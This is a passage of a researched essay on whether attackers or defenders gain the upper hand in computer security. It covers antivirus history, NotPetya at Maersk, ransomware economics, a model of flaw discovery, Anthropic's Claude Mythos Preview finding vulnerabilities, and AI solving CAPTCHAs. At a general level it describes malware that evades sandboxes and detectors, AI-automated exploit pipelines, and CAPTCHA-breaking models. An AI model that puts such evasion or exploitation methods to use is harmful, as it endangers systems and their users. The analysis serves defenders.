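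The first polymorphic virus, 1260, attacked computers running DOS. A veteran of the antivirus company McAfee Associates recalls in We Live Security (2015), the blog of the antivirus company ESET, that it appeared in 1989 and evaded scanners for about four hours, until a McAfee programmer wrote an algorithm to find it. This is one person's memory, and customers still had to obtain the update, which could well have taken weeks at the time. Even so, the lead was very short for a technique that had seemed likely to make signature detection useless.

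Defenders later found a more general way to detect encrypted viruses, which was to run a suspicious file briefly inside a simulated computer. The virus has to decrypt itself before it can do anything else, and the scanner can then search the simulated memory for the decrypted code. Some virus writers responded with metamorphic malware, which rewrites its whole body and so has no constant code to find. Scanners now also score files on suspicious features, such as compressed code or an unusual mix of system functions, and flag any file whose score passes a threshold. Legitimate programs often have some of these features, so a lower threshold catches more malware but produces more false positives.

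### Why no detector can be perfect

In the 1980s the computer scientist Fred Cohen proved that no program can detect every virus without error. Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, published the result together with experiments on working viruses. *Cure of Computer Viruses* sets out the argument with a program that it calls a "contradictory virus":

1. Suppose that a detector D can examine any program and always answer correctly whether it is a virus.
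2. Write a program CV that contains a copy of D and begins by running D on CV itself.
3. If D answers "virus", CV infects nothing. CV is therefore not a virus, and D was wrong.
4. If D answers "not a virus", CV infects another program. CV is therefore a virus, and D was wrong again.
5. Since D is wrong in both cases, no such detector can exist.

The proof is sound, but it did not settle the contest between virus writers and antivirus companies, because the companies never needed a perfect detector. If a scanner flags CV, its only error is blocking a harmless program that nobody wants. A defender can accept some false positives and some missed viruses, and the proof sets no lower limit on their number.

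The advantage also depends on who moved last. Every detector misclassifies some virus, but once defenders have a copy of that virus, they can add it to the detector. The attacker can then write another. For some viruses that keep rewriting themselves, even a detector built for just one of them must make errors, though again the errors may be few. Cohen's result rules out a permanent win for defenders who rely on scanners, but it is consistent with the advantage swinging back and forth forever.

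Defenders can also avoid having to decide whether an unknown program is a virus by letting a computer run only programs on an approved list. Phones that install apps only from an official store work roughly this way. The approval process is also fallible, and users lose some freedom to run what they like.

### Worms and the hardening of Windows

In the 1990s viruses spread only as fast as people exchanged floppy disks or opened email attachments, which gave defenders time to respond. With worms, defenders no longer had that time. In January 2003 the Slammer worm infected most of the vulnerable database servers on the internet within about ten minutes, so a team that could produce a new signature in four hours, as McAfee's did in 1989, would have been far too late. That August the Blaster worm spread through ordinary Windows computers whose owners had done nothing more than go online.

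Microsoft responded in August 2004 with Service Pack 2 for Windows XP, which turned on a firewall by default, so strangers' machines could no longer reach most of the services that worms attacked. Windows Vista, released in 2007, ran ordinary programs without administrator rights. The notes from Rutgers University suggest that taking these rights away may be the most effective preventive measure, because malware without them can't alter system files or install itself deep in the operating system.

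Harley (2015), in *Hype heuristics, signatures and the death of AV (again)*, partly credits operating systems with the near-extinction of true viruses, though not of malware in general. For this one method of attack, the advantage has shifted only towards defenders. Attackers moved to persuading people to install malware themselves. A firewall doesn't prevent this, and users who believe they are installing something useful will enter the administrator password when asked. Worms have not disappeared either. Conficker infected millions of Windows machines from late 2008, and two more large outbreaks followed in 2017.

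### The "death" of antivirus

In May 2014 Brian Dye, a senior vice president at Symantec, one of the largest sellers of antivirus software, told the *Wall Street Journal* that antivirus was "dead" and caught only about 45% of attacks. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2014) agreed in *Is Antivirus Dead?* that antivirus could not stop the growing share of malware designed to get past it, but thought it still stopped the unsophisticated attacks that reach everyone. A reader pointed out below the post that Dye had meant antivirus was dead as a way to make money.

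Symantec's 45% detection rate means little unless we know which attacks the company counted. Suppose a scanner catches 99% of common malware and 5% of malware written to evade it. If nine in ten attacks use common malware, the scanner catches about 90% of all attacks. If only 43% do, it catches about 45%. Antivirus companies have long published test results close to 100%, which could also be accurate if the tests used mostly common malware.

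Harley, who worked with ESET, replied that critics were attacking a product that no longer existed. Antivirus software had relied on much more than fixed signatures for decades, and its researchers had always said that no single product was enough. Harley also noticed that announcements that antivirus was dead tended to coincide with big trade shows and to come from companies selling something else. We Live Security likewise advises readers to ask who profits from the claim. That is good advice, but it applies to ESET, which made its money from antivirus, as well as to Symantec, which was then promoting services for handling break-ins. Signatures had probably stopped being enough on their own well before 2014, and most defenders seem to have noticed.

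### Watching what programs do

A virus writer can change the bytes of a program much more easily than its purpose. Ransomware still has to encrypt files, and a program that steals passwords still has to record what the user types. Defenders therefore run suspicious files in a sandbox, an isolated computer that records what the files do. Attackers have responded with malware that checks for signs of a sandbox, or waits hours or days before doing anything. Defenders can instead watch programs on the real machine and flag abnormal activity. But this also flags updates and unusual work, and staff who receive too many false alarms begin to ignore them.

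In *Whetstones*, Luo (2026), at the Communication University of China, tested this kind of defence against malware that adapts. Luo built both the malware and the defence and ran them on an isolated group of virtual Linux machines. The malware was about 600 kilobytes and had learned through repeated trials when to act, when to wait and how to imitate common system tools. It stole a file, set itself up to stay on the machine and communicated with its operator without triggering any of four widely used security products, including Microsoft Defender.

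Luo's detector records each event on a machine as eight items, such as the program, its parent program and the time since the last event, and a small language model learns which combinations are normal. A separate check looks for programs that act at regular intervals, because people tend to work in bursts and the malware acted more steadily. It divides the standard deviation of the gaps between a program's actions by their mean, and flags a result below 1.5. For example, gaps of 7, 8, 7 and 8 seconds give 0.07 and are flagged, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 57 seconds give 1.6 and pass.

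The detector flagged 93% of the malware's events. The study's summary sets this beside a false positive rate of 3.84%, but that rate applies to new machines after the detector has adjusted to each of them. With all its checks running, the system flagged about a quarter of harmless events:

| Test | Attack events flagged | Harmless events flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Luo's malware, all checks | 93.0% | 24.7% |
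| Luo's malware, rhythm check only | 89.7% | 9.3% |
| Luo's malware, all but the rhythm check | 73.9% | 21.5% |
| Public recordings of human attackers | 63.4% on average | 4.7% to 24.4% |

Even a 3.84% false alarm rate would mean 3,840 false alarms a day on a machine that produces 100,000 harmless events daily, unless the system combined many of them into one. Luo leaves a test with a limited number of alarms to future work. In the public recordings, from an exercise by the US defence research agency DARPA, detection ranged from 23% to 87% and was lowest when the attackers behaved most like ordinary users.

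Luo then let the malware evolve. Every version survived ordinary rule-based protection, so there was no selection pressure, much as Hill's simulated players stopped developing when their opponents never learned. Luo added a hunter that searched for the malware every 90 seconds and killed it, and all nine versions died. In a later round, Luo allowed longer pauses between actions and a choice of folders to hide in. One of eight new versions survived all three of its ten-minute runs, and the hunter's patrols never detected it. It acted at irregular intervals and kept its files in an ordinary, visible folder, which the defence did not search for. A sweep near the end of each run deleted some of its files, but the program was already in memory and kept running. Luo has proposed a fix but not yet tested it.

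Despite this, Luo concludes that the economics favour defenders, who can train on hundreds of thousands of stored events, while malware learns only by acting on a live machine and risking discovery. This advantage is real but probably smaller than Luo suggests. The detector's code is public, so an attacker could rehearse against it in private and would lack only the record of what is normal on the target machine. Luo also argues that the best attackers remain human because people can plan without making live attempts, but a capable language model can do that too, and some recent malware already uses one to choose its actions. Because one author built both the malware and the detector, and the runs were short, the 93% is weak evidence of how the detector would perform against other attackers.

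### A machine that cannot vouch for itself

Luo's detector relies on the operating system to report events accurately. This assumption fails when a rootkit, a type of malware, takes over the core of the operating system. When an antivirus program requests a list of files, the rootkit removes its own files from the list. A better scanner on the same machine may not help, because it would rely on the same compromised system.

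Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed in a 1984 lecture how an attacker could hide malicious code from people who read a program's source code. People write programs as readable source code, and a compiler translates it into instructions for the machine. Suppose an attacker alters the compiler so that whenever it translates the login program, it adds a secret password that always works. The password doesn't appear in the login program's source code, but anyone who reads the compiler's source code can find the alteration.

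Thompson then made the compiler recognize its own source code as well. Whenever it translates a new version of itself, it adds both tricks to the result. The attacker translates this altered compiler once and then deletes the tricks from the source code. Every compiler made with the altered one still contains them, although they no longer appear in the source code of either program. The secret password would still work even if an owner read every line and rebuilt everything from source.

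The computer scientist David Wheeler later devised a test for a suspect compiler that uses a second, unrelated compiler the attacker has not touched. The owner translates the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler, then uses the result to translate the same source code again. If nobody has tampered with the suspect compiler, the final file should match it byte for byte. The second compiler doesn't have to be perfect, as long as it doesn't contain the same tricks.

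Most owners of infected computers start the machine from clean installation media, so that the infected system never runs, then erase the disk, reinstall everything and copy their documents back from a backup. The installation media and the backup are trusted fallbacks. This method is much simpler, and it works even if nobody finds out what the malware was or how it hid. Its main weakness is that some malware in firmware, the software built into the hardware, can survive a reinstallation. The owner may then have to replace the hardware.

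### NotPetya and Maersk

In June 2017, attackers put the NotPetya malware into an update of M.E.Doc, an accounting program that most companies doing business in Ukraine had to use. The US and British governments later identified the attackers as the Russian military. NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but victims who paid had no way to recover their files, because the attackers wanted to cause damage rather than make money. Nagaraj and Lee warn that attackers of this sort are missing from most of the historical record.

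The best-documented victim is the Danish shipping company Maersk. Adam Banks, its head of information security at the time, described the attack at a conference covered in Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025). Andrew Powell, who took over the job a year after the attack, also described it in Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US firms* (2019). NotPetya entered through Maersk's office in Odesa and, according to Powell, did most of its damage within seven minutes. Banks ordered the whole network shut down, which took six to eight hours. Only 8 of the 3,492 computers in the Copenhagen office still worked. Powell puts the total loss at 49,000 laptops and more than 1,000 applications.

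Maersk's worst loss was Active Directory, the system that records every user and machine on a Windows network and what each may do. Without it, staff could not log in to any system they rebuilt. Maersk kept copies on many servers, but the servers were connected to one another, and NotPetya destroyed all the copies but one. Engineers found the intact copy on a server in the Lagos office, which a power cut had taken offline before the attack. An administrator removed the server's hard drive, and Maersk sent its corporate jet to collect them both.

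Microsoft had found a way to break the encryption, Banks says, but only one device at a time, which was far too slow. The data was technically recoverable, but in practice a victim without backups lost most of it. Banks decided to rebuild everything from a clean copy of Windows. About 2,000 Maersk staff and 10,000 people from Deloitte and IBM took part. The team couldn't buy enough USB sticks to send the software to every office, so it used the networks of Microsoft, IBM and Deloitte instead. Employees coordinated their work through WhatsApp on their own phones. Restoring Active Directory took nine days, and the business took three months to come fully back online.

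In 2019 Dark Reading cited cost estimates of nearly $300 million, while Banks puts the attack and recovery at $700 million, not counting lost revenue. Banks and Powell also give different impressions of how much depended on Lagos. Powell recalls that Maersk thought it had nothing left to restart the network with. Banks says the drive saved as much as four weeks, which implies that Maersk would eventually have recovered without it. Banks was there, and other facts support this view. NotPetya had not touched the mainframes, the Linux machines or the main storage system, so the company still had backups of much of its data, although the index to them was on an infected server. Maersk could also draw on thousands of outside specialists and on companies whose networks still worked.

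Powell later advised other firms to keep backups offline. "There is no such thing as online backup any more," he said, as quoted in Riviera's *Maersk's chief information security officer shares how the company changed*. An attacker who can reach the original can usually reach a connected copy. But if a company keeps offline backups for 90 days and malware waits 100 days before doing damage, the company has no clean copy of its programs, although it may still have clean documents. NotPetya spread and destroyed data almost at once, which made it devastating but left older backups clean.

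### Backups and ransom payments

Ransomware gangs also try to destroy backups, since a victim who can restore the data has less reason to pay. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) surveyed 2,158 organizations that ransomware had hit in the previous year. Attackers encrypted data in 56% of cases, up from 50% a year earlier but below the peak of 76% in 2023. Of the victims with encrypted data, 66% restored at least some of it from backups, up from 54%, and 48% paid the ransom. Some did both, and only 2% recovered no data.

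That 2% probably understates permanent loss, because an organization that closed after an attack is unlikely to answer a survey. Sophos, which sells security software, surveyed organizations with 100 to 5,000 employees, and smaller ones may well have worse backups. Recovery also cost $1.7 million on average, excluding the ransom. In 16% of attacks the criminals stole data as well as encrypting it, and a hospital that restores its stolen records from a backup can't make them private again.

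The most recent official US figures on ransomware come from FinCEN (2025), the US Treasury's financial crime agency, which bases them on reports from banks and other financial firms. Reported payments reached a record of about $1.1 billion in 2023, from 1,512 incidents. In 2024 they fell by a third to $734 million, according to the Atlanta Fed's *Bank Security Act (BSA) Report for 2024 Finds Drop in Value* (2026), but the number of incidents fell by only 2%.

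The best figures for 2025 come from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. It counted about $820 million in ransom payments worldwide and expects the total to reach $900 million as it identifies more payments, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* (2026). Its total for 2024 was $892 million, so the gangs' income hardly changed, although they claimed 50% more attacks. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* reports that the share of victims who paid fell from 78.9% in 2022 to 63.8% in 2024 and then to 28.8% in 2025. The last drop is suspiciously steep. Gangs announce their own victims and have reason to exaggerate, and each false claim lowers the apparent share who paid.

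Sophos's payment rate of 48%, up from 26% in 2020, seems to contradict this decline, but it covers only victims whose data the attackers encrypted. If 56% of attacks encrypt data and 48% of those victims pay, about 27% of all victims pay, which is close to the Chainalysis figure for 2025. Sophos and Chainalysis cover different groups of victims, so some of this agreement may be luck.

Attacks did not decline when ransom income fell, which suggests that income is not the main thing driving them. If it were, growing income would have made the contest self-reinforcing. One reason attacks did not decline is that breaking in has become very cheap. Some criminals specialize in gaining access to companies and selling it, and The Record reports that the average price fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026. Chainalysis traced about $14 million in payments to these sellers in 2025, less than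 2% of that year's ransoms. Gangs could lose most of their income and still afford to buy access to thousands of companies.

Defenders have stopped the growth of ransomware income without reducing the number of attacks. Better incident response and pressure from regulators seem to have persuaded more victims not to pay. Police have also broken up several large gangs, and many of the smaller ones that replaced them use badly written malware whose encryption defenders can undo. But the remaining gangs are going after larger victims, and the median payment rose from $12,738 to $59,565 in a year. Ransoms are only a small part of the harm. The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover caused more than $2.5 billion in economic damage, about three times what all ransomware gangs collected that year.

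## Finding and patching software flaws

Malware often gets onto a computer through a flaw, a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something its makers never intended. An attacker who knows of a flaw can use it on any machine that lacks the fix, called a patch. Defenders have to find flaws before attackers do and then get patches onto millions of machines, and they can do one well and the other badly. In March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in Windows. Two months later the WannaCry worm used that flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers that lacked the patch.

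A zero-day is a flaw that attackers use before a patch exists, and an n-day is a flaw with a patch that some users haven't installed. Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the software's makers privately and wait up to 90 days before publishing, which gives the makers time to write a patch. Releasing the patch protects the people who install it but puts everyone else in more danger, because attackers can study what it changed to find the flaw.

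### When both sides search harder

Better search tools help attackers and defenders alike. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked which side gains when both invest more in finding flaws. In their model, a program has N flaws, and they measure the attacker's effort A and the defender's effort D by the number of flaws each can expect to find. The number of zero-days the attacker can expect to acquire is:

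E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the chance that the defender has missed any given one. The "min" only stops either side from finding more flaws than exist.

When attackers and defenders both invest more in finding software flaws, the attacker benefits at first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern "offensive-then-defensive" scaling, or OD-scaling. In a program with 10 flaws, if each side finds 1, the attacker can expect 0.9 zero-days, because the two will rarely find the same flaw. If each finds 5, the expected number rises to 2.5. If each finds 9, it falls back to 0.9, and if each finds all 10, the attacker has none.

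The effort needed for an attack changes in the same way. An attacker needs to find only 2 flaws to expect one zero-day if the defender finds 5 of the 10, but has to find all 10 if the defender finds 9. The defender's last 4 units of effort therefore multiply the effort the attacker needs by five.

The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that defenders gain little by looking for flaws, because attackers are unlikely to find the same ones. In the model, this holds when both sides put in little effort. If each side finds 1 of 10 flaws, the expected overlap is only 0.1 flaws, but if each finds 9, it is 8.1.

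Defenders gain the later advantage only if they can make a known flaw harmless and if the flaws are few enough that a determined search can find nearly all of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence could meet the second condition, since a ship can't fill the air around it with interceptors. If they are right, more missiles on both sides would keep helping the attacker.

Their model also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are independent and that nobody adds new flaws during the search. If both sides use similar tools and so tend to find the same flaws, the defender does better. New flaws help the attacker. The model has only one round. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the pattern to hold in a longer contest, but they did not test this.

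### A simplified example with ten flaws

An attacker may need only one usable flaw, so the chance of having at least one can matter more than the expected number. The following example simplifies Garfinkel and Dafoe's model and rests on no data. A program has 10 flaws, each side independently finds each flaw with probability *p*, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds at once. The attacker then holds any particular flaw unfixed with probability *p*(1 − *p*), and holds at least one with probability:

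1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))¹⁰

Real defenders take time to write patches and install them. Let *q* be the share of the defender's discoveries that it has fixed on its own machines when the attack comes. The probability for one flaw becomes *p*(1 − *qp*), and the attacker's chance of holding at least one usable flaw changes as follows:

| Chance of finding each flaw (*p*) | All discoveries fixed | 90% fixed | 50% fixed |
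|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 61% | 61% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 96% | 99% |
| 0.9 | 61% | 85% | 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 9% | 68% | 99.9% |

If the defender fixes flaws as soon as it finds them, the attacker's chance of success rises to 94% as both sides search better, then falls to 9%. Most of that fall disappears if the defender has fixed only 90% of the flaws it has found. The attacker then has a 65% chance when both sides find every flaw, slightly more than when both search badly (*p* = 0.1). The defender must fix more than about 91% of the flaws it finds for perfect search to leave it safer than it was at *p* = 0.1. If it fixes half or fewer, better search always helps the attacker. Slow patching violates Garfinkel and Dafoe's condition that a defender who knows about a flaw can make it harmless.

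Large programs are harder to secure than small ones. With 1,000 flaws instead of 10 and instant fixes, an attacker still has a usable flaw almost every time at *p* = 0.99. The chance drops to about 9% only when both sides find 99.99% of the flaws. In practice, attackers often need several flaws to get past layers of protection, so the defender's position is better than these figures suggest. Still, the example shows that "eventually" could be a long time for an operating system with tens of millions of lines of code.

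### Fuzzing

Fuzzing is an automated way of finding flaws. A program called a fuzzer feeds software huge numbers of random or slightly damaged inputs and records which ones cause crashes, since a crash often points to a flaw. In the late 1980s, Barton Miller and his students at the University of Wisconsin tried this on standard Unix programs and crashed or froze about a quarter to a third of them.

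When fuzzers were first deployed at scale, people worried that they would help attackers find flaws faster. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that they did. But fuzzing has since become a standard tool for defenders. Google's OSS-Fuzz service, which began in 2016, continuously tests important open-source programs, whose code anyone may read and reuse, and reports crashes to their maintainers.

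Fuzzing gave defenders some advantages. They could fuzz a program before releasing it, when no attacker had a copy. Two fuzzers running on the same program also tend to find many of the same crashes, and in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model this overlap helps the defender.

Fuzzing is an encouraging precedent, though a slow one. More than 25 years passed between Miller's experiment and OSS-Fuzz, and attackers could use fuzzers throughout. Fuzzers only find crashes, and turning a crash into an exploit, a working method of attack, took rare skills, which gave defenders more time to patch. Fuzzers also never came close to finding every flaw. In 2026 an AI model found one in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, that 16 years of heavy fuzzing and human review had missed.

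### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

That model was Claude Mythos Preview, which the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026. Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic compared it with the company's previous model on flaws in one part of the Firefox browser. The older model produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Only a month earlier, Anthropic had written that the older model was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

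Firefox's makers had already patched all the flaws in this test in the browser's next version. The result therefore shows how much easier it has become to attack people who have not updated, not that 181 attacks would have worked on an up-to-date browser. Other results were more worrying for people who do update. Mythos Preview found zero-days in every major operating system and browser, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

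Anthropic did not train the model specifically for attacks. Carlini and colleagues attribute its skill to general improvements in coding and reasoning, which also make it better at writing patches. But at the time of the announcement, more than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched.

Anthropic held the model back from the public and gave early access to about 50 companies and other organisations that build important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, this raises the defender's effort but not the attacker's. If software has 10 flaws and the attacker finds 1, raising the number the defender finds from 1 to 9 cuts the expected number of zero-days from 0.9 to 0.1, with no stage in between at which attackers gain. A head start is probably the best way for defenders to avoid that stage, but it ends when attackers get a similar AI model,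 and it helps only if defenders install patches before then.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 22 May, reports that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an older model two versions earlier. Google's own searches were also finding more flaws in its Chrome browser. SecurityWeek's *Google’s Surge in Chrome Vulnerability Discoveries Likely Driven by AI* reports that Chrome's security notices credited Google with only a handful of discoveries in late March and early April, but 100 in the notice of 5 May.

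Patching open-source software went much less well. Anthropic's scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects produced 23,019 possible flaws. Outside experts checked 1,752 of those the model had rated as serious and confirmed 90.6% as real and 62.4% as serious. Checking takes time, and the maintainers, many of them volunteers, were already receiving a flood of poor AI-written reports. Some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch the serious flaws they fixed, but they had patched only 75 of the 530 that Anthropic had reported, or 14%.

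On the same day, Anthropic's public dashboard listed 1,596 flaws of all severities as reported and 97 as patched (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). Anthropic explained the gap partly by saying that most of the reports were still within their 90-day window. That was fair in May but no longer true by September. Five months into the project, VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks on software flaws, counted 202 patched flaws in Anthropic's records. Even if all 202 were among the 1,596 reported by May, only 13% of that group had a recorded fix after the window closed. The number of reported flaws without a recorded fix had grown from about 1,500 to 2,096.

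Anthropic says its count probably misses some fixes, because maintainers sometimes patch a flaw without announcing it. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier says there is "something fishy" about the low number of patches, and calls it "just not true" that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models. He also objects that outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for much of this. The checks by outside experts and Mozilla's 271 fixes are good evidence that the flaws are real, but weaker evidence that Mythos was far ahead of its rivals, since Mozilla compared it only with another Anthropic model.

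Companies have patched their own code much faster than the open-source projects have. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a flaw-finding tool to business customers, those customers used one of Anthropic's less capable models to patch over 2,100 flaws, about ten times as many as the open-source projects fixed in five months. The slow step therefore seems to be checking, reporting and patching flaws in other people's software, particularly when the maintainers are unpaid.

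### How attackers used flaws in 2026

Attackers also had better tools in 2026. In May, the Google Threat Intelligence Group for the first time identified a criminal with a zero-day exploit that it believed had been developed with the help of AI. The criminal had planned to use the exploit against many victims at once.

The group then studied flaws disclosed and exploited between January 2025 and August 2026, in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*. Attackers were known to have used only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed that year, or about 1 in 431. This small share is not very reassuring, because it would fall if researchers published thousands of minor flaws that no attacker wanted. The number of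 flaws that attackers used is a better measure, and it went up. The monthly averages below for all exploited flaws and for high-risk ones come from dividing Google's totals by the number of months:

| Flaws exploited per month | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10.6 | 17.6 |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| Rated high-risk by Google | 2.3 | 9.4 |

The rise in zero-days is larger than the usual variation from year to year. The Google Threat Intelligence Group counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, or between 6.5 and 8.3 a month. But zero-days account for only about 3 of the 7 additional flaws exploited each month. The rest were n-days, and Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to turn patches and public announcements into exploits quickly.

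AI may not have caused all of this growth. The US government's flaw database received 263% more submissions in 2025 than in 2020, according to Greig's *Google* (2026), a news report on the study, and much of that rise came before AI models were good at finding flaws. But Google probably undercounts discoveries by AI, since the public records have no standard label for them. Half of the flaws it could attribute to AI would let an attacker run programs remotely on the victim's machine, compared with 26% of other flaws. The researchers think this is largely because defenders point their AI tools at the most sensitive software.

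VulnCheck's figures for the first half of 2026 are more favourable to defenders. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for other flaws. The share of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day of publication fell from 28.9% in 2025 to 23.4%. A VulnCheck researcher concluded that, for now, AI was more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first. VulnCheck counted nearly 500 exploited flaws in six months, while Google counted 141 in eight, so the two must be counting differently.

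But VulnCheck also found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80. An owner who took 100 days to install a patch would have beaten the typical attack in 2025 but not in 2026. These delays also suggest that many owners patch very slowly, since attackers would gain little by first exploiting a flaw 80 days after publication if nearly everyone had fixed it. Together, the two sets of figures suggest that defenders have gained ground in finding flaws and lost some in patching them.

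In November, Google reported that attackers had automated the whole process of turning patches into attacks. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, describes software that Google's researchers found on an exposed server alongside victims' data. The software used several AI models to examine new patches for popular web applications, write exploits and run them without human involvement. Two months earlier, Google had said it had not seen attackers use such a fully automated system. The researchers noted that attackers may find it more efficient to work from patches for known flaws than to search for zero-days.

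Suppose instead that, in the ten-flaw example, the defender finds 90% of the flaws and has fixed 90% of those, while a weak attacker can find only 1% of the flaws alone. If the attacker ignores patches, it has about a 2% chance of holding a usable flaw. If it learns of every flaw the defender has found by studying the patches, the chance rises to 61%. Nearly all of the risk then comes from flaws the defender has found but not finished fixing.

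In some cases, defenders already have only days to install a patch. After two flaws were disclosed in PaperCut, a program that manages office printers, security researchers used language models to build working exploits within a day. Four days after the disclosure, attackers began a campaign, probably also using AI, that hit hundreds of organisations. They took control of one organisation's whole network within minutes. Few organisations test and install every patch within four days, and those that patch monthly would usually have been too late.

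Installing a patch also doesn't remove an attacker who has already used the flaw. In February an AI research agent found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was using the flaw within four days of its publication, and five more groups were using it within seven. They stole data and installed malware. A victim who patched on the eighth day would still have had to find that malware or rebuild from clean copies, as Maersk did after NotPetya.

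### Will defenders come out ahead?

Anthropic and Google both expect the advantage to swing to defenders. Anthropic's Carlini and colleagues think attackers could gain in the short term if AI companies release their models carelessly, but that defenders will eventually use such models to fix flaws before new code ships. deSouza, who runs Google's security products, likewise predicts in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* (2026) that code will become harder to exploit than ever, after "a critical window of risk". Both companies sell AI and security tools, so they have an interest in this forecast. But it matches Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, and fuzzing followed roughly the same pattern.

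The case for defenders is strongest when a rich company writes, tests and updates its own software. Google can search Chrome for flaws before each release with more computing power than most attackers have, and the browser then updates itself on most users' machines. In the ten-flaw example, both *p* and *q* could get close to 1.

Elsewhere, attackers may keep some advantages. An attacker needs an AI agent to work only once, even if it fails a hundred times first. Defenders have to test patches before installing them, because a bad patch can shut down a hospital's computers as effectively as an attack. Better AI can speed up these tests, but somebody still has to decide when to restart a machine that patients depend on.

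Defenders must also find flaws faster than programmers add new ones, and AI has made it much easier to write new programs. Google counted 2,076 flaws in AI-related software between January 2025 and August 2026, more than 1,500 of them disclosed in 2026. Much of this software hardly existed a few years ago. If programmers check new code with AI before releasing it, the number of flaws should fall in the long run, but they will have to use some of the time AI saves them in writing code to check it.

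Small organisations may well do worse than large ones even if defenders as a group come out ahead. Many have nobody whose job is to install patches, and they were not among the roughly 50 partners in Project Glasswing. VulnCheck found that a third of the flaws attackers used in the first half of 2026 were in content management systems, the programs that run many ordinary websites. Because an automated system can try every potential victim, attackers no longer have to choose which ones are worth their time, and small businesses can no longer rely on being overlooked.

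Small organisations can move to online services whose providers install patches for them, which is probably the best answer for most of them. Much the same happened with email, where small providers bought filtering from specialists or lost users to a few large companies. Moving to these services would make the average small business safer but more dependent on the companies that run them, and a single flaw in one service could affect millions of customers at once.

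Better flaw-finding steadily shifts the advantage towards the attacker on devices that no longer receive patches. Many home routers and factory controllers stay in use for years after the manufacturer has stopped supporting them, so every flaw that anyone finds in them remains usable. In the ten-flaw example with no fixes, the attacker's chance of having a usable flaw rises from 65% at *p* = 0.1 to 99.9% at *p* = 0.5, and it does not fall at higher values of *p*. The owner can stop this shift only by disconnecting or replacing the device.

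## CAPTCHAs and the programs that solve them

Websites use CAPTCHAs on sign-up forms, login pages and ticket sales to stop programs from opening thousands of accounts, as spammers did, or trying thousands of stolen passwords. CAPTCHAs share a weakness with devices that no longer receive patches. The puzzles have to be easy enough for ordinary people to solve, and programs get better at solving them each year while people don't.

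The search engine AltaVista introduced the first known CAPTCHA in 1997 to stop programs from submitting web addresses in bulk. This kind of spam fell by 95%, according to United Nations University's *Why CAPTCHAs Are Losing Ground to AI*. In 2003 the computer scientists Luis von Ahn, Manuel Blum, Nicholas Hopper and John Langford set out the theory, defining a CAPTCHA as a program that generates and grades tests that most people can pass but current programs can't. The name stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". "Public" means the test should hold up even if attackers know exactly how it works, so its security has to come from a problem that nobody yet knows how to solve by computer.

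Von Ahn and his colleagues thought that society would gain either way. As long as the test held, websites could keep programs out, and if somebody broke it, artificial intelligence would have advanced. Unlike cipher designers, who choose problems that they hope will stay hard, the CAPTCHA designers chose problems that AI researchers were working on and would probably solve one day, so they had reason to expect that programs would catch up with people.

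### Distorted text and image grids

The first CAPTCHAs showed distorted letters, which programs soon began to read. In 2003 Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik published a program that had a 92% success rate on a CAPTCHA that Yahoo was using. Designers responded by distorting the letters more, which made them harder for people to read too. In a 2018 test that United Nations University cites, people mistyped about 9% of text CAPTCHAs, and nearly 30% when capital letters mattered.

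Programs now outperform people on some text puzzles. For *MCA-Bench*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2025) trained a small AI model on each of 20 kinds of puzzle. It read 98.5% of distorted words, while people read 84.0%. If equal numbers of people and such programs took that test, 54% of those who passed would be programs. The same model solved only 1.5% of puzzles that required swapping jigsaw pieces, while people solved 80.5%.

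Google bought the CAPTCHA service reCAPTCHA in 2009 and later had users pick out traffic lights or buses from a grid of street photographs. Live Science's *Are CAPTCHAs obsolete in the age of AI?* reports that researchers' programs could solve these grids about 70% of the time in 2016. In 2024 Andreas Plesner and colleagues at ETH Zurich reached 100%, using a model others had built to recognise objects in pictures.

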